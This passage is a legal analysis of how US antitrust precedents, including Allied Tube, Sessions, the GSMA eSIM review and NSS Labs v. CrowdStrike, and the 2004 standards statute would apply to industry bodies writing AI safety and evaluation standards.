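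Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought Allied had a stronger claim to immunity than the railroads. If state legislatures had held hearings and written electrical codes themselves, Allied and its supporters could have testified without antitrust liability. White did not think they should be treated differently just because legislatures let a private body draft the code and then adopted it almost automatically. He also complained that the phrase "context and nature" gave lower courts no usable guidance.

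White mainly feared that the ruling would discourage people from taking part in the useful work of writing codes. More than 400 private organizations were doing this work, and any strict safety code excludes some products. A company that honestly and successfully argued that a rival's product was dangerous would cause the rival the same loss that Allied had caused, and could face the same lawsuit, with a jury deciding whether the product was safe. White expected companies to keep quiet or stay away, and codes to get worse as a result, because the people who design and sell a product usually know the most about it.

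This fear has some basis. The jury believed that Allied's concern about safety was partly genuine, and still found it liable. But a company that loses its immunity can still defend its conduct under the rule of reason. One that sent its own engineers to present fire tests would be in a far better position than Allied, which sent people who could not follow the debate. White's point is stronger for frontier AI, where a standards body can hardly bar the competing laboratories' experts from voting. The laboratories have no immunity for harm that the resulting standard causes in the market, so experts who vote to exclude a rival's method should record their technical reasons.

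### When an official's decision does the harm

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, established the converse of the *Allied Tube* rule in *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1994), a case about leaking fuel tanks. According to the opinion, Sessions repaired underground tanks by cutting them open and coating the inside with epoxy, while Joor made new steel tanks. A lining cost about as much as a new tank, but it saved the owner the cost of digging up the old one and avoided a long interruption of business.

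Joor's president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee of the Western Fire Chiefs Association, which published a model fire code. He told the subcommittee that lining was unsafe and would void a tank's safety certification, exposing the association to lawsuits. The claim about certification was false, and a trial judge later found that Robbins had knowingly made false statements. Sessions presented its side at the subcommittee's last meeting. After its representatives left, Robbins persuaded the members to require the removal of leaking tanks, which in effect banned lining. The members knew about his financial interest and approved the change unanimously. Robbins then wrote to fire officials and customer groups about the amendment before the association adopted it. Local officials who had readily given Sessions permits began to refuse them, and its business declined sharply.

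In 1987 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a ruling that Joor was immune. On 27 June 1988, two weeks after *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the appeals court to reconsider. The case went back to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, which held Joor liable in 1991, reasoning that lying to a code committee is not a valid way to influence government.

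In 1994 the Ninth Circuit reversed again, because Sessions's losses had a different source from Indian Head's. Indian Head had lost sales in places where its conduit was legal. Sessions had proved only losses from officials' refusals of permits, and had not shown that anyone still free to line a tank had decided against it because of the code. The court held that when a government decision causes the harm, the people who urged it are immune even if they lied. Otherwise judges would have to examine each official's decision to find out whether the lie had caused it. The court also reasoned that disinterested officials are accountable to the people their decisions affect, while competitors who combine to restrain trade are not. One of the three judges dissented.

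The result is hard on Sessions, since the lie led to no liability precisely because officials acted on it. It is also broad, because some of the towns that refused permits may never have enacted the fire code. Officials in such towns often enforced it anyway by rejecting whatever did not conform. The decision binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, but most of the leading American AI developers have their headquarters there.

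### One AI rule, three kinds of loss

Suppose a private association publishes a safety standard that requires AI agents working on a company's computer systems to get a person's approval before they delete or overwrite any data. A smaller developer sells an agent that acts without asking but keeps copies, so that the customer can reverse any change for 30 days. An expert panel recommends accepting this as an alternative. Three large developers, whose agents all ask for approval, enrol 300 employees as members and vote the recommendation down. Over the next two years, the smaller developer loses $30 million in profits in three ways.

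The smaller developer loses $9 million in states with no law on the subject, where banks and retailers refuse its agent because it does not meet the standard or because their insurers object. Indian Head recovered for losses of this kind. If the smaller developer proves that the three large ones violated the Sherman Act, it can recover the $9 million, trebled to $27 million.

The smaller developer loses another $15 million because two states write the approval rule into law and it can no longer sell its agent there. It cannot recover this loss from the states or from the three developers, even if the three lobbied for the laws with misleading evidence. Its remedy is to persuade the legislatures to change the rule.

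The smaller developer loses the last $6 million because a health regulator in a third state, which has no statute on agents, uses its general powers to stop hospitals from using any agent that fails the standard. Under *Sessions*, the developer cannot recover this loss either. The answer is less clear if a public hospital declines to buy the agent, because it is then acting as a customer. In *Omni*, the justices left open a possible exception where a government participates in a market instead of regulating it. That exception would concern the government's own immunity, and it is uncertain whether the three developers would be liable for a public buyer's refusal.

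The smaller developer would have to separate these losses, which is harder in practice than in an example with round numbers. A bank in a state whose law takes effect next year may turn the agent down today because of both the standard and the coming law. The best evidence would be a written statement from a customer who was legally free to buy, saying that it refused because of the standard. Emails in which the large developers' sales staff told customers about the failed vote would also help. As more governments adopt the standard, an excluded company can recover less, even though its total losses grow. Allied pointed out that most of the anticompetitive effect in its case came from governments' adoption of the Code, and Indian Head received nothing for that part.

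### Laws that refer to industry practice

California's SB 53 refers to industry standards without adopting any. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the law's text in the AGORA database, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer must then comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million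 each.

SB 53 does not name a particular standard or specify who decides what the industry's consensus is. By contrast, some state laws enact the National Electrical Code, and the EU's AI Act gives certain European standards legal effect. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to industry best practices, but apparently allows that approach to depart from some of them.

Suppose the three large developers agree that the approval rule for agents is now the industry's consensus, and customers drop the smaller developer for ignoring it. That loss comes from the customers' decisions, so SB 53 does not make the agreement immune. The law requires each developer to write a framework, but not to agree with the others on its contents. A more explicit invitation to agree would not necessarily protect them, because in *Omni* the Supreme Court repeated the old rule that a state cannot protect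 violations of the Sherman Act just by authorising them. In other cases the Court has protected private conduct that a state both clearly authorises and actively supervises, but under SB 53 the state does neither for the industry's consensus.

Other effects of SB 53 come from the state's own decisions, so developers are immune from antitrust liability for them. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and it then made the frameworks compulsory. A company that grows past the revenue threshold cannot recover its compliance costs from the companies that started the practice. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", taking account of widely accepted standards and input from industry, academics and the open-source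 community. Developers may jointly lobby the department for a definition that would bring a rival under the law.

The most awkward case arises when a developer writes an industry standard into its framework and then fails to meet it. The Attorney General could seek a penalty, which would turn a private standard into a legal duty for that one company. The company probably could not recover the penalty from those who wrote the standard, because a public official imposed it and the company chose to make the commitment.

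Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that Congress let federal agencies start formal standard-setting processes, identify best practices that have emerged from industry commitments, and hold companies to them. Under such a law, companies' antitrust exposure would depend heavily on when an agency adopted a practice. They would be immune from liability for losses caused by the agency's requirement, but not for losses from the period when the practice was only an agreement among companies.

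### Official encouragement without a law

Companies sometimes make an agreement because officials have encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the federal government prosecuted major oil companies for price fixing. In 1935 and 1936, the companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it from depressing prices in the Midwest. At trial they tried to introduce evidence that federal oil officials had encouraged the programme and cooperated with it. They also tried to introduce background on the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era law that let officials make such arrangements immune from antitrust law by approving them.

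The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude this evidence, and upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. The Court said government employees may have known about the buying and "winked at" it or tacitly approved it, but Congress had specified exactly how to obtain immunity and the companies had not done so. If informal approval were enough, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would decide national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen. Even formal approval would have lapsed when the Act expired in June 1935, and the companies kept buying into 1936.

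The decision is consistent with *Noerr* and *Sessions*. The fire officials in *Sessions* made their own decisions to refuse permits, whereas the officials in the oil case imposed nothing and the companies propped up prices themselves. A cabinet secretary who invites five AI developers to settle on a common testing standard also imposes nothing, so the six companies that have promised the White House minimum standards cannot treat the invitation as antitrust immunity.

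Government encouragement may still be useful as evidence. *Socony-Vacuum* was a price-fixing case under the per se rule, so the companies' reasons were irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, a written request from a safety agency could help developers show that a problem was real and that they were trying to solve it. The request would not stop a customer or competitor from suing, or bind the next administration. Developers who want immunity must either persuade government to impose the rule itself or obtain an exemption from Congress. The justices in *Socony-Vacuum* treated a continuing conspiracy as renewed each day by its members, so an agreement that was lawful under a temporary exemption could become unlawful the day after the exemption ended.

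## The eSIM investigation: what openness, balance and due process require

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court called for procedures that keep interested members from biasing a standard, but it did not list them. The Department of Justice gave more detail in November 2019, when it ended an investigation of GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile network operators. GSMA had written the specification for eSIMs, and its operator members had controlled every stage of the work.

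### How the operators wrote the standard

A traditional SIM is a removable card that connects a phone to one operator's network. An eSIM is built into the phone, and the customer downloads an operator's "profile" to it over the internet. This makes it much easier for customers to change operator, or to use a local one while travelling, and harder for operators to keep them.

GSMA had more than 750 operators and over 350 other companies as members, but only operators could be full members or sit on its board. It began work on eSIMs in 2011 as part of a European standards body's effort, and wrote its own standard when that effort stalled. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Department's Antitrust Division, described the process in *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (2019). A committee of operators decided what the standard had to achieve, and a committee of manufacturers and other companies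 then worked out the technical design. A meeting of all participants approved both by simple majority, and then a committee of operators with seats on GSMA's board had to approve the result. A senior GSMA executive assured an American operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use".

Three parts of the resulting standard worried the Department most:

- Every compliant phone had to include a feature that let an operator lock it to its own network.
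- The user had to confirm every switch between profiles. This ruled out a service that automatically moved the phone to the strongest or cheapest network, which at least one operator could otherwise have offered.
- Only one profile could be active at a time, so a customer could not take work calls through one operator and personal calls through another on the same phone. Delrahim accepted that this would have been technically difficult anyway, but thought the rule discouraged companies from solving the problem.

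North American operators also wanted a more durable lock. After they lost a vote on it in GSMA's normal process, they started a separate process in their regional group, with only operators taking part, to make the lock mandatory in North America.

Manufacturers could not easily ignore the standard. Operators sold most smartphones in the United States, and an operator-controlled testing organization, the PTCRB, had made the standard part of its certification. The PTCRB had also required its operator members to agree not to distribute uncertified smartphones. It dropped that rule shortly before the letter, after the Division raised concerns.

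The Department objected that operators and manufacturers would normally have bargained over these features one deal at a time. An operator that insisted on locks might have lost a popular phone to a competitor. The operators avoided that risk by agreeing on the standard. Delrahim did not object to a common method of downloading profiles, which benefits everyone, but the restrictions did not appear necessary for it. GSMA's own staff had called some of the provisions "business benefits".

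An AI standard could contain a similar restriction. Suppose a business uses software that sends each request to whichever AI model is cheapest or best suited to it. A security standard that required a person to confirm every change of model would make this software nearly useless. The standard's drafters might argue that an unfamiliar model could mishandle private data. But the business could deal with that risk by approving a list of models once, so the repeated confirmation would look like a way to keep customers from switching.

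### New procedures, and a letter that binds very little

The investigation lasted nearly two years, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter to the GSMA*, and ended without a lawsuit. GSMA drafted new procedures, called AA.35, and in July 2019 asked the Department whether it would challenge them.

Under AA.35, one group writes a standard and another approves it, and non-operators can join both. Operators can hold only one of the two top posts in each group. The drafting group must seek consensus and, if it cannot reach it, needs 71 percent of the vote. In the approving group, a standard needs separate majorities of the operators and the non-operators. Anyone who votes against must explain why, and an independent panel hears appeals about any part of the process. Operators cannot change these rules on their own, because a change needs the same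 double majority. The double majority is probably the most important reform, because GSMA had about twice as many operators as other members, so opening the committees to everyone might have achieved little by itself.

Delrahim replied that the Department had no present intention to challenge AA.35, or future standards "based solely on the process" that produced them. The Department could therefore still object to a standard's content. He also warned that side agreements among members would remain open to antitrust scrutiny, and said the Department would check whether the next version kept the restrictions. GSMA publicly presented the letter as conclusive proof that the Department had found no violation. That overstated the letter, because Delrahim had called the old process "deeply flawed" and had said only that the Department did not currently intend to challenge the new one.

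GSMA developed the next version, *RSP Architecture* (2023), under AA.35. It provides for phones that use more than one profile at once, and it keeps the policy rules through which operators enforce their subscription terms. The new procedures may have helped to remove the one-profile limit, but progress on the technical problems could also explain the change.

A business review letter gives limited protection even to the companies that ask for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), the letter applies only to those who joined in the request. The Division considers only proposed conduct, so GSMA could not use the procedure to clear the standard it had already published. The Division "remains completely free" to sue later, although according to the regulation it had never brought a criminal case against companies that had disclosed everything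 and been told it did not intend to act. Applicants must hand over all relevant data, most of which becomes public unless they show good cause to keep it confidential.

The Division stopped issuing these letters in 2021 and announced on 8 July 2026 that it would resume, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). It used to reply within three to six months, and the law firm thinks staff shortages could slow its replies. AI developers who applied in December 2026 could hardly count on an answer by the end of January.

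### The five safeguards

Delrahim compared GSMA's old process with five attributes that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses to define a voluntary consensus standards body. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) directs federal agencies to use such bodies' standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that accredits US standards bodies, has turned the same ideas into detailed rules called the Essential Requirements. The current edition is ANSI (2025), which ANSI (2026) confirmed was still in force without change. A group can publish a standard without following either document, but under a law Congress passed in 2004, bodies that use procedures of this kind face lower antitrust damages.

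- Openness means that anyone with an interest in the standard can participate on equal terms and see how the body works. ANSI prohibits undue financial barriers, and does not let a body reserve votes for members of a particular organization. This prevents incumbents from settling the important questions in private, as GSMA's operators did when they set the requirements before the manufacturers began work.
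- Balance means that a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved and no single interest dominates the decisions. It prevents an interest group from letting everyone in and then outvoting them.
- Due process means published procedures, adequate notice, enough time to study drafts, access to other people's objections, and an impartial way to resolve disputes. It prevents capture by surprise. Hydrolevel, for instance, had no notice of the question that ruined its business.
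- An appeals process gives participants an impartial hearing if they think the body has broken its rules. It prevents the people who run a committee from bending the procedures for their allies. The right covers only procedure, but under ANSI's rules that includes a complaint that a technical objection did not get due process.
- Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections. ANSI requires more than a simple majority and gives two-thirds of the votes cast as an example. This stops a narrow majority from imposing its preferences on everyone else.

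A consensus rule also makes it easier to keep a competitor's product out of a standard. Under a two-thirds rule, the steel companies in *Allied Tube* could have blocked plastic conduit by recruiting 32 voters instead of 230.

Delrahim thought that openness, due process and appeals were worth little without balance, because there would be no diversity of opinion for them to protect. This fits GSMA, where manufacturers could argue freely but operators made the final decision. But balance alone is not enough. A balanced boiler committee would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the chairman answered the question without consulting the other members.

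### A twelve-seat committee

ANSI's "historical" criteria for balance are numerical. No interest category should make up more than one third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of any other committee. ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that misses the target must try to recruit more widely, so the one-third figure is a guide.

A hypothetical non-profit body is writing a standard for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its committee has twelve seats. Frontier developers hold six, cloud computing companies hold two and an investment fund holds one. A bank, a university researcher and a testing laboratory hold one each.

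The developers have six of the twelve seats, two more than the guide allows for a safety standard. For any other standard they would be within the guide, because six is not a majority. The lower limit makes it harder for one group to control the vote. If a proposal needs two-thirds and everyone votes, eight members must agree, so any five developers can block it. The six can also pass a proposal over opposition if enough of the other members abstain, because ANSI's example does not count abstentions towards the two-thirds. If three abstain because they cannot follow the technical detail, the developers win by six votes to three.

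The body could respond to complaints by replacing two developers with another cloud company and another investment fund. The committee would then have four developers, three cloud companies, two investors and three others, with no category above one third. But suppose each cloud company owns a large stake in one of the developers and sells it computing power, and both funds hold developers' shares. Nine of the twelve members would still have a financial interest in the developers' success. If the original cloud companies and fund had the same links, that is the same number as before.

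| Members | Original committee | After relabelling | Rebuilt committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud companies with stakes in developers | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Investors in developers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Users of AI models | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Independent researchers, testers and public representatives | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total financially tied to developers | 9 | 9 | 4 |

ANSI's rules provide some protection against this. A standards body must define distinct interest categories and must not create one to avoid the balance requirements. It normally classifies members by the business interests of their employers or sponsors. Members must disclose funding from other organizations so that the body can decide whether the funding affects their classification. A university researcher, for example, would have to disclose that a laboratory pays for their travel to meetings. But ANSI does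 not say how large a stake would make a cloud company count as a producer, and it requires no test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

An AI standards body should therefore write its own rule. It could, for example, count a member as a developer if the member's employer owns more than 5 percent of a developer or gets more than 10 percent of its revenue from one. Setting these figures before anyone is appointed matters more than what they are. The body should not treat all cloud companies alike. A cloud company that owns no part of any developer and hosts many competing models may want a standard that many models can meet, which would bring its interests closer to those of the customers.

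The rebuilt committee has four developers, four users (perhaps a bank, a hospital, a software company and a government purchaser) and four people independent of both groups. At least one developer seat should go to a smaller company and one to a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. ANSI's guide does not require this, but if the four largest laboratories held all four developer seats, the developers most likely to be harmed by an exclusionary standard would have no vote.

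If everyone votes, the four developers cannot block a proposal that all eight other members support. But if one of the eight abstains, the proposal gets seven votes out of eleven and fails. GSMA's 71 percent threshold would give the four developers a veto even if everyone voted, because eight of twelve is only 67 percent.

The body could also keep all six developers and adopt GSMA's double majority, so that a standard would need a majority of developers and a majority of everyone else. This would keep more technical knowledge on the committee, but it would let three of the six developers block any safety requirement. It would be a poor choice where outsiders most need the power to require a test.

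### Is balance too slow for AI?

Many people in AI would object that by the time a balanced committee agrees on a test, developers have replaced the models the test was meant for. They might add that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the laboratories, while the one-third guide gives most of the votes to others.

The complaint about speed is serious. Jesse Dunietz, who leads work on AI standards at NIST, the federal standards agency, reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that stakeholders want standards on some topics "ASAP". They also want expertise from a much wider range of people, which suggests they do not think the laboratories have all the relevant knowledge.

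NIST's answer is to do more of the work before a formal committee meets. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes and revises a thorough "zero draft", and submits it to a standards body, whose members can still change it. NIST launched the project in March 2025 and released its first full public draft, on documentation for AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Its draft on testing was still an outline then. Sixteen months for a first draft is not fast, and the formal process had yet to begin. The larger benefit may be that a government agency, rather than a leading laboratory, writes the committee's starting text.

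ANSI has a much faster procedure, the provisional standard, for circumstances that the standards body must describe publicly. The committee can vote after as little as two weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. Members see one another's comments, but the body need not try to resolve them or offer an appeal. Anyone harmed can later ask for the standard's withdrawal. The body must start the normal process within 45 days of approval, and the provisional standard expires after two years at most.

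This procedure cuts back due process and appeals but leaves the decision with the same committee, so a body can act quickly without giving up balance. It does need to have a balanced committee in place before the emergency. Other procedures can save time too:

- US bodies can adopt an identical international standard from ISO or IEC through an expedited ANSI procedure, also with ballots as short as two weeks. This helps only if the international standard already exists.
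- NIST's information technology laboratory can develop American National Standards by canvass, which means polling interested parties on a draft instead of convening a committee. It updated its rules for this in *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025).
- Under what ANSI calls continuous maintenance, a committee considers proposed changes to any part of a standard on a published schedule. A body could use this to replace an outdated AI test without reopening the whole standard.

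Balance limits how many votes the laboratories have, but they can still draft text, run experiments and explain the results. ANSI also asks for users with the necessary technical knowledge whenever possible. The other members need to know enough to question what the laboratories tell them, so a standards body may have to pay for independent technical advice. Openness is harder to reconcile with some AI tests, because publishing the exact questions could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. A committee could publish the method and the pass mark while an independent tester keeps the questions secret.

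Developers do not have to wait for a committee before making their own models safer, because Section 1 does not cover a developer that adopts a draft test on its own. They take a greater antitrust risk if they agree to keep enforcing a provisional standard after it expires. By then the committee will have had up to two years to reach consensus and failed, and the developers would be enforcing a rule that only they had agreed on.

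## The NSS Labs case: what the 2004 standards statute protects

In June 2004, Congress passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, which gave standards bodies some of the relief Justice Powell had wanted for them in *Hydrolevel*. Courts must judge a qualifying body under the rule of reason, and the body can limit antitrust damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. The Act does very little for the companies whose employees sit on the body's committees. A standards body invoked the Act in *NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike*, a lawsuit about tests of antivirus software. The Department of Justice told the court that the body had not yet shown that it qualified.

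### A research law extended to standards bodies

In 1984 Congress passed a statute that relaxed antitrust law for joint research. In 1993 it extended the relief to joint production and renamed the statute the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The 2004 Act amended that statute, sections 4301 to 4306 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, to add standards bodies.

Congress explained in the Act that plaintiffs could name a standards body as a co-defendant even when it was unlikely to be liable, and that such bodies generally had little money to defend themselves. Without relief, Congress thought, they might have to cut back their work. It also found that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations by others, which was nearly the opposite of the view the *Hydrolevel* majority had taken of ASME.

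### Who and what the Act covers

The Act applies to a "standards development organization", which makes voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. No agency certifies that a body meets this definition, so the body decides for itself whether it qualifies. A court may have to review that decision years later.

The last sentence of the definition excludes "the parties participating in the standards development organization". Under another provision, the Act does not change how antitrust law treats those parties. If a developer's engineer helps draft a standard and votes for it, the standards body can invoke the Act but the developer cannot.

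The Act covers most of what a standards body does: developing, issuing, revising, interpreting and maintaining a standard, setting policies on intellectual property, and using the standard in conformity assessment (checking whether products meet it). Because it covers interpretation, the Act could protect a letter like the one in *Hydrolevel*. But the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the Department of Justice's brief in the *NSS Labs* case, argues that a body must also have used the required procedures for the activity in dispute. On that view, a letter that one chairman wrote alone would probably not be protected.

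Congress excluded three kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standard or the conformity assessment reasonably requires it
- agreements that divide a market between competitors
- agreements that set or restrain prices.

A committee that writes a security test for AI models could therefore ask developers what the test would cost them to run, because it needs to know whether small companies can afford the test. It would lose the Act's protection if it asked what they charge banks. Group boycotts are not on the Act's list of excluded conduct, so courts still apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body accused of organising one through its standard. This made the Act valuable to the defendant in *NSS Labs*.

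### A $10 million loss

Two of the Act's protections are automatic, according to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. One is the rule of reason, which applies under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The other allows a standards body that defeats an antitrust claim to recover its legal fees, which a winning defendant normally has to pay itself. It can recover them only if the claim, or the plaintiff's conduct of the case, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

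To qualify for the limit on damages, the body must notify the Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The Department then publishes a short notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Under the U.S. Code, protection begins on publication, or 30 days after the agencies receive the notice if publication is late. It covers only lawsuits filed after it begins, so a plaintiff who sues earlier can still claim treble damages. Publication does not mean the government has approved the standard, and nobody may cite it in court as evidence that the standard is lawful.

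Suppose a standard costs a small AI company $10 million in lost profits, and a court finds that the standards body violated the Sherman Act. The body owes $30 million without an effective notice, but only $10 million plus interest with one. Under the U.S. Code, that interest normally runs from the earliest date on which the company can prove an injury. Simple interest at 4 percent for five years would add $2 million, bringing the total to $12 million. In either case, the body pays the company's reasonable legal fees. A developer that took part in the violation and stood to benefit directly from the standard could still owe the full $30 million.

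Legal fees can cost a defendant more than the trebling of damages. In *Hydrolevel*, trebling added $2.2 million to the second jury's award, about half of what the lawyers claimed in fees. Under the 2004 Act, ASME would not have owed the $2.2 million, but it would have owed interest and could still have had to pay the fees.

The Act does not grant immunity. A standards body that has followed every procedure and filed every notice can still lose under the rule of reason, pay damages and face an injunction. The federal agencies can still investigate it and sue.

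### The antivirus vendors and the tester

NSS Labs tested security software. In its public tests, it compared competing products and sold the results to customers, including the vendors. It also tested individual products privately for their makers. In 2017 it gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike called the testing faulty and incomplete and asked a court to block the report, but the judge refused, according to TechTarget.

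The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, has both vendors and testers as members, and most are vendors. In September 2018 NSS Labs, then a member, sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. The suit ended before NSS Labs had to prove its allegations. *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises them.

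NSS Labs alleged that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organised a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017. It said the vendors agreed there that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester who did not follow it. They also allegedly agreed to use licence terms that prohibited comparative testing of their products.

AMTSO adopted its standard in May 2018. The standard required testers to disclose their test plan to vendors in advance, but did not tell them how to test. NSS Labs objected that vendors could then tailor their products to the test and leave buyers with a false impression of security. AMTSO justified the standard by saying that opaque or unfair tests waste money that vendors could spend on research, and that tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicate.

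The same month, a Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members that the company would not deal with testing firms that ignored the standard. Two days later, other vendors announced the same policy at an AMTSO meeting, according to the complaint. NSS Labs refused to comply and kept testing without notice. It argued that the vendors' refusal to deal was a group boycott, unlawful both per se and under the rule of reason.

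### The Justice Department's objection

AMTSO responded that it was a standards development organization, so the 2004 Act barred every per se claim against it. Symantec and ESET, as AMTSO members, asked the court to extend the same protection to them, although the Act's definition of such an organization excludes its participants.

On 26 June 2019, after the hearing, the Department of Justice filed its statement. Makan Delrahim, who wrote to GSMA about eSIMs five months later, signed it first. The Department urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. AMTSO had merely asserted that it met each requirement and had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The Department argued that a vote of, say, 70 percent does not show consensus between interest groups if one group has most of the votes.

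The Department also argued that the standards body should have to prove that it qualifies, because it knows its own procedures best and because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The Department knew of no earlier decision on who bears that burden.

AMTSO replied that this reading would eviscerate the Act, according to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, an account by Schwabe, the law firm that represented it. The firm worried that the Act would be of little use to standards bodies if they had to prove at trial that they qualified. The complaint is fair, since Congress passed the Act partly because standards bodies could not afford long lawsuits.

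The Department nevertheless had the better reading. Congress made balance part of the definition, and a court cannot tell whether a body is balanced without facts about its members and voting rules. A body with good records could often establish those facts well before trial. A ruling in AMTSO's favour would not have ended the lawsuit, because the rule-of-reason claims would have remained.

### The rulings and the end of the suit

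On 13 August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the whole complaint but let NSS Labs amend it. She left open whether the Act applied, saying only that there "may be factual issues". She also noted that AMTSO's standard covered what information testers and vendors must exchange and prescribed no testing method.

The per se claims failed, at least for the time being, on grounds other than the Act. Freeman found that the foreword gave a plausible reason to think the standard helped competition, and she knew of no case that had applied the per se rule to standard setting of this kind. NSS Labs argued that the vendors' boycott was separate from the standard, but she read the complaint as describing a single scheme.

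This was generous to the vendors. AMTSO's foreword explains why a tester might share its plans, but not why competing vendors would need to agree with one another to shun testers who decline. Freeman did invite NSS Labs to describe conduct that was not grounded in the standard.

The rule-of-reason claims failed because the complaint left out too much:

- It did not connect ESET to the alleged agreement. ESET had in fact voted against the standard.
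- It did not show how AMTSO had joined a boycott. AMTSO bought no testing services and had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members.
- It named four markets but did not say what else customers could buy instead.
- It gave no market shares. Freeman could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 percent or 100 percent of the vendors that might hire NSS Labs.
- It did not link NSS Labs's lost revenue to any harm to competition. The standard itself had not stopped NSS Labs from testing in its own way.

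NSS Labs filed an amended complaint at the end of August, and the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the firm that represented Symantec, NSS Labs withdrew the case on 3 December 2019, just before its response was due. NSS Labs withdrew without prejudice, so it kept the right to sue again.

AMTSO then asked for its legal fees under a California law against suits that chill free expression, not under the 2004 Act, which would have required it to show that NSS Labs's claims were frivolous or brought in bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020) because AMTSO had filed its motion under the California law only in case the judge refused to dismiss the complaint, and NSS Labs withdrew before she ruled.

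AMTSO thus got rid of the lawsuit but had to pay its own costs, and it never established that the Act covered it. Schwabe wrote in 2019 that there had been little evidence that the Act had limited liability as intended. The firm advised standards bodies to explain in the standard itself how it helps competition, and to say clearly in public statements that the standard is voluntary. This is sensible, but an explanation in the standard carries less weight once a plaintiff has evidence of how companies used it.

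### From antivirus tests to AI evaluations

*NSS Labs* is the closest precedent for a standard on evaluating AI models. AMTSO's standard concerned how outsiders test a product, and the alleged victim was a tester, whereas the boiler and conduit cases concerned rules about a product and the victim made a competing one. AI evaluators have the same conflict with the companies they test. A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them, which makes the results poor evidence of how the model handles anything else. But developers also have legitimate reasons to want contact with the evaluator, because one who sets a model up wrongly or tests an outdated version may publish a misleading result.

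Suppose five AI developers and three evaluators belong to an association. Its standard requires an evaluator to send each developer the full test plan, including the questions, 30 days before testing. A fourth evaluator, which sells comparative safety reports to hospitals and banks, refuses. The five developers agree to close its accounts.

The association would have trouble using the 2004 Act. Developers hold five of the eight votes, so it would struggle to prove balance. It would also have to persuade a court that the Act covers a rule about advance notice, and Freeman's remark about AMTSO's standard does not settle that question. The Act would more likely cover a standard that set out a method for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Even if the association qualified, the Act would not protect the developers.

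The evaluator could make a stronger case than NSS Labs did. If it has messages in which the five developers agree to close its accounts, it can show both the agreement and who joined it. It can show market power if the five make most of the models that hospitals and banks buy. It can also prove lost access more easily than NSS Labs, which said that it was still testing, because customers use most leading models over the internet and the developer can shut out a particular user at any time. The developers could not shut the evaluator out of an open-weight model, since it could run its own copy.

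The evaluator would also have to show harm beyond its own lost sales. Its best evidence would come from hospitals that relied on its reports to choose between models and can no longer compare them. If buyers cannot tell which model is safer, developers have less reason to compete on safety.

The association could avoid most of this risk with a narrower standard that requires evaluators to disclose the model version, the settings and the general type of test, and to give developers a week to point out errors before publication. This would address the legitimate complaints without revealing the test questions. Each developer should then decide for itself which evaluators to work with.

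### MLCommons filed as a research venture

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, has filed notices under this part of the law since 2020 as a joint research venture rather than a standards body. Its first notice, in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020), listed more than 40 members, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Harvard University. The venture's aims included joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning".

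The choice affects who gets protection:

| | Standards body | Joint research venture |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the Act | The body, but not participating companies | The companies and others that are parties to the venture |
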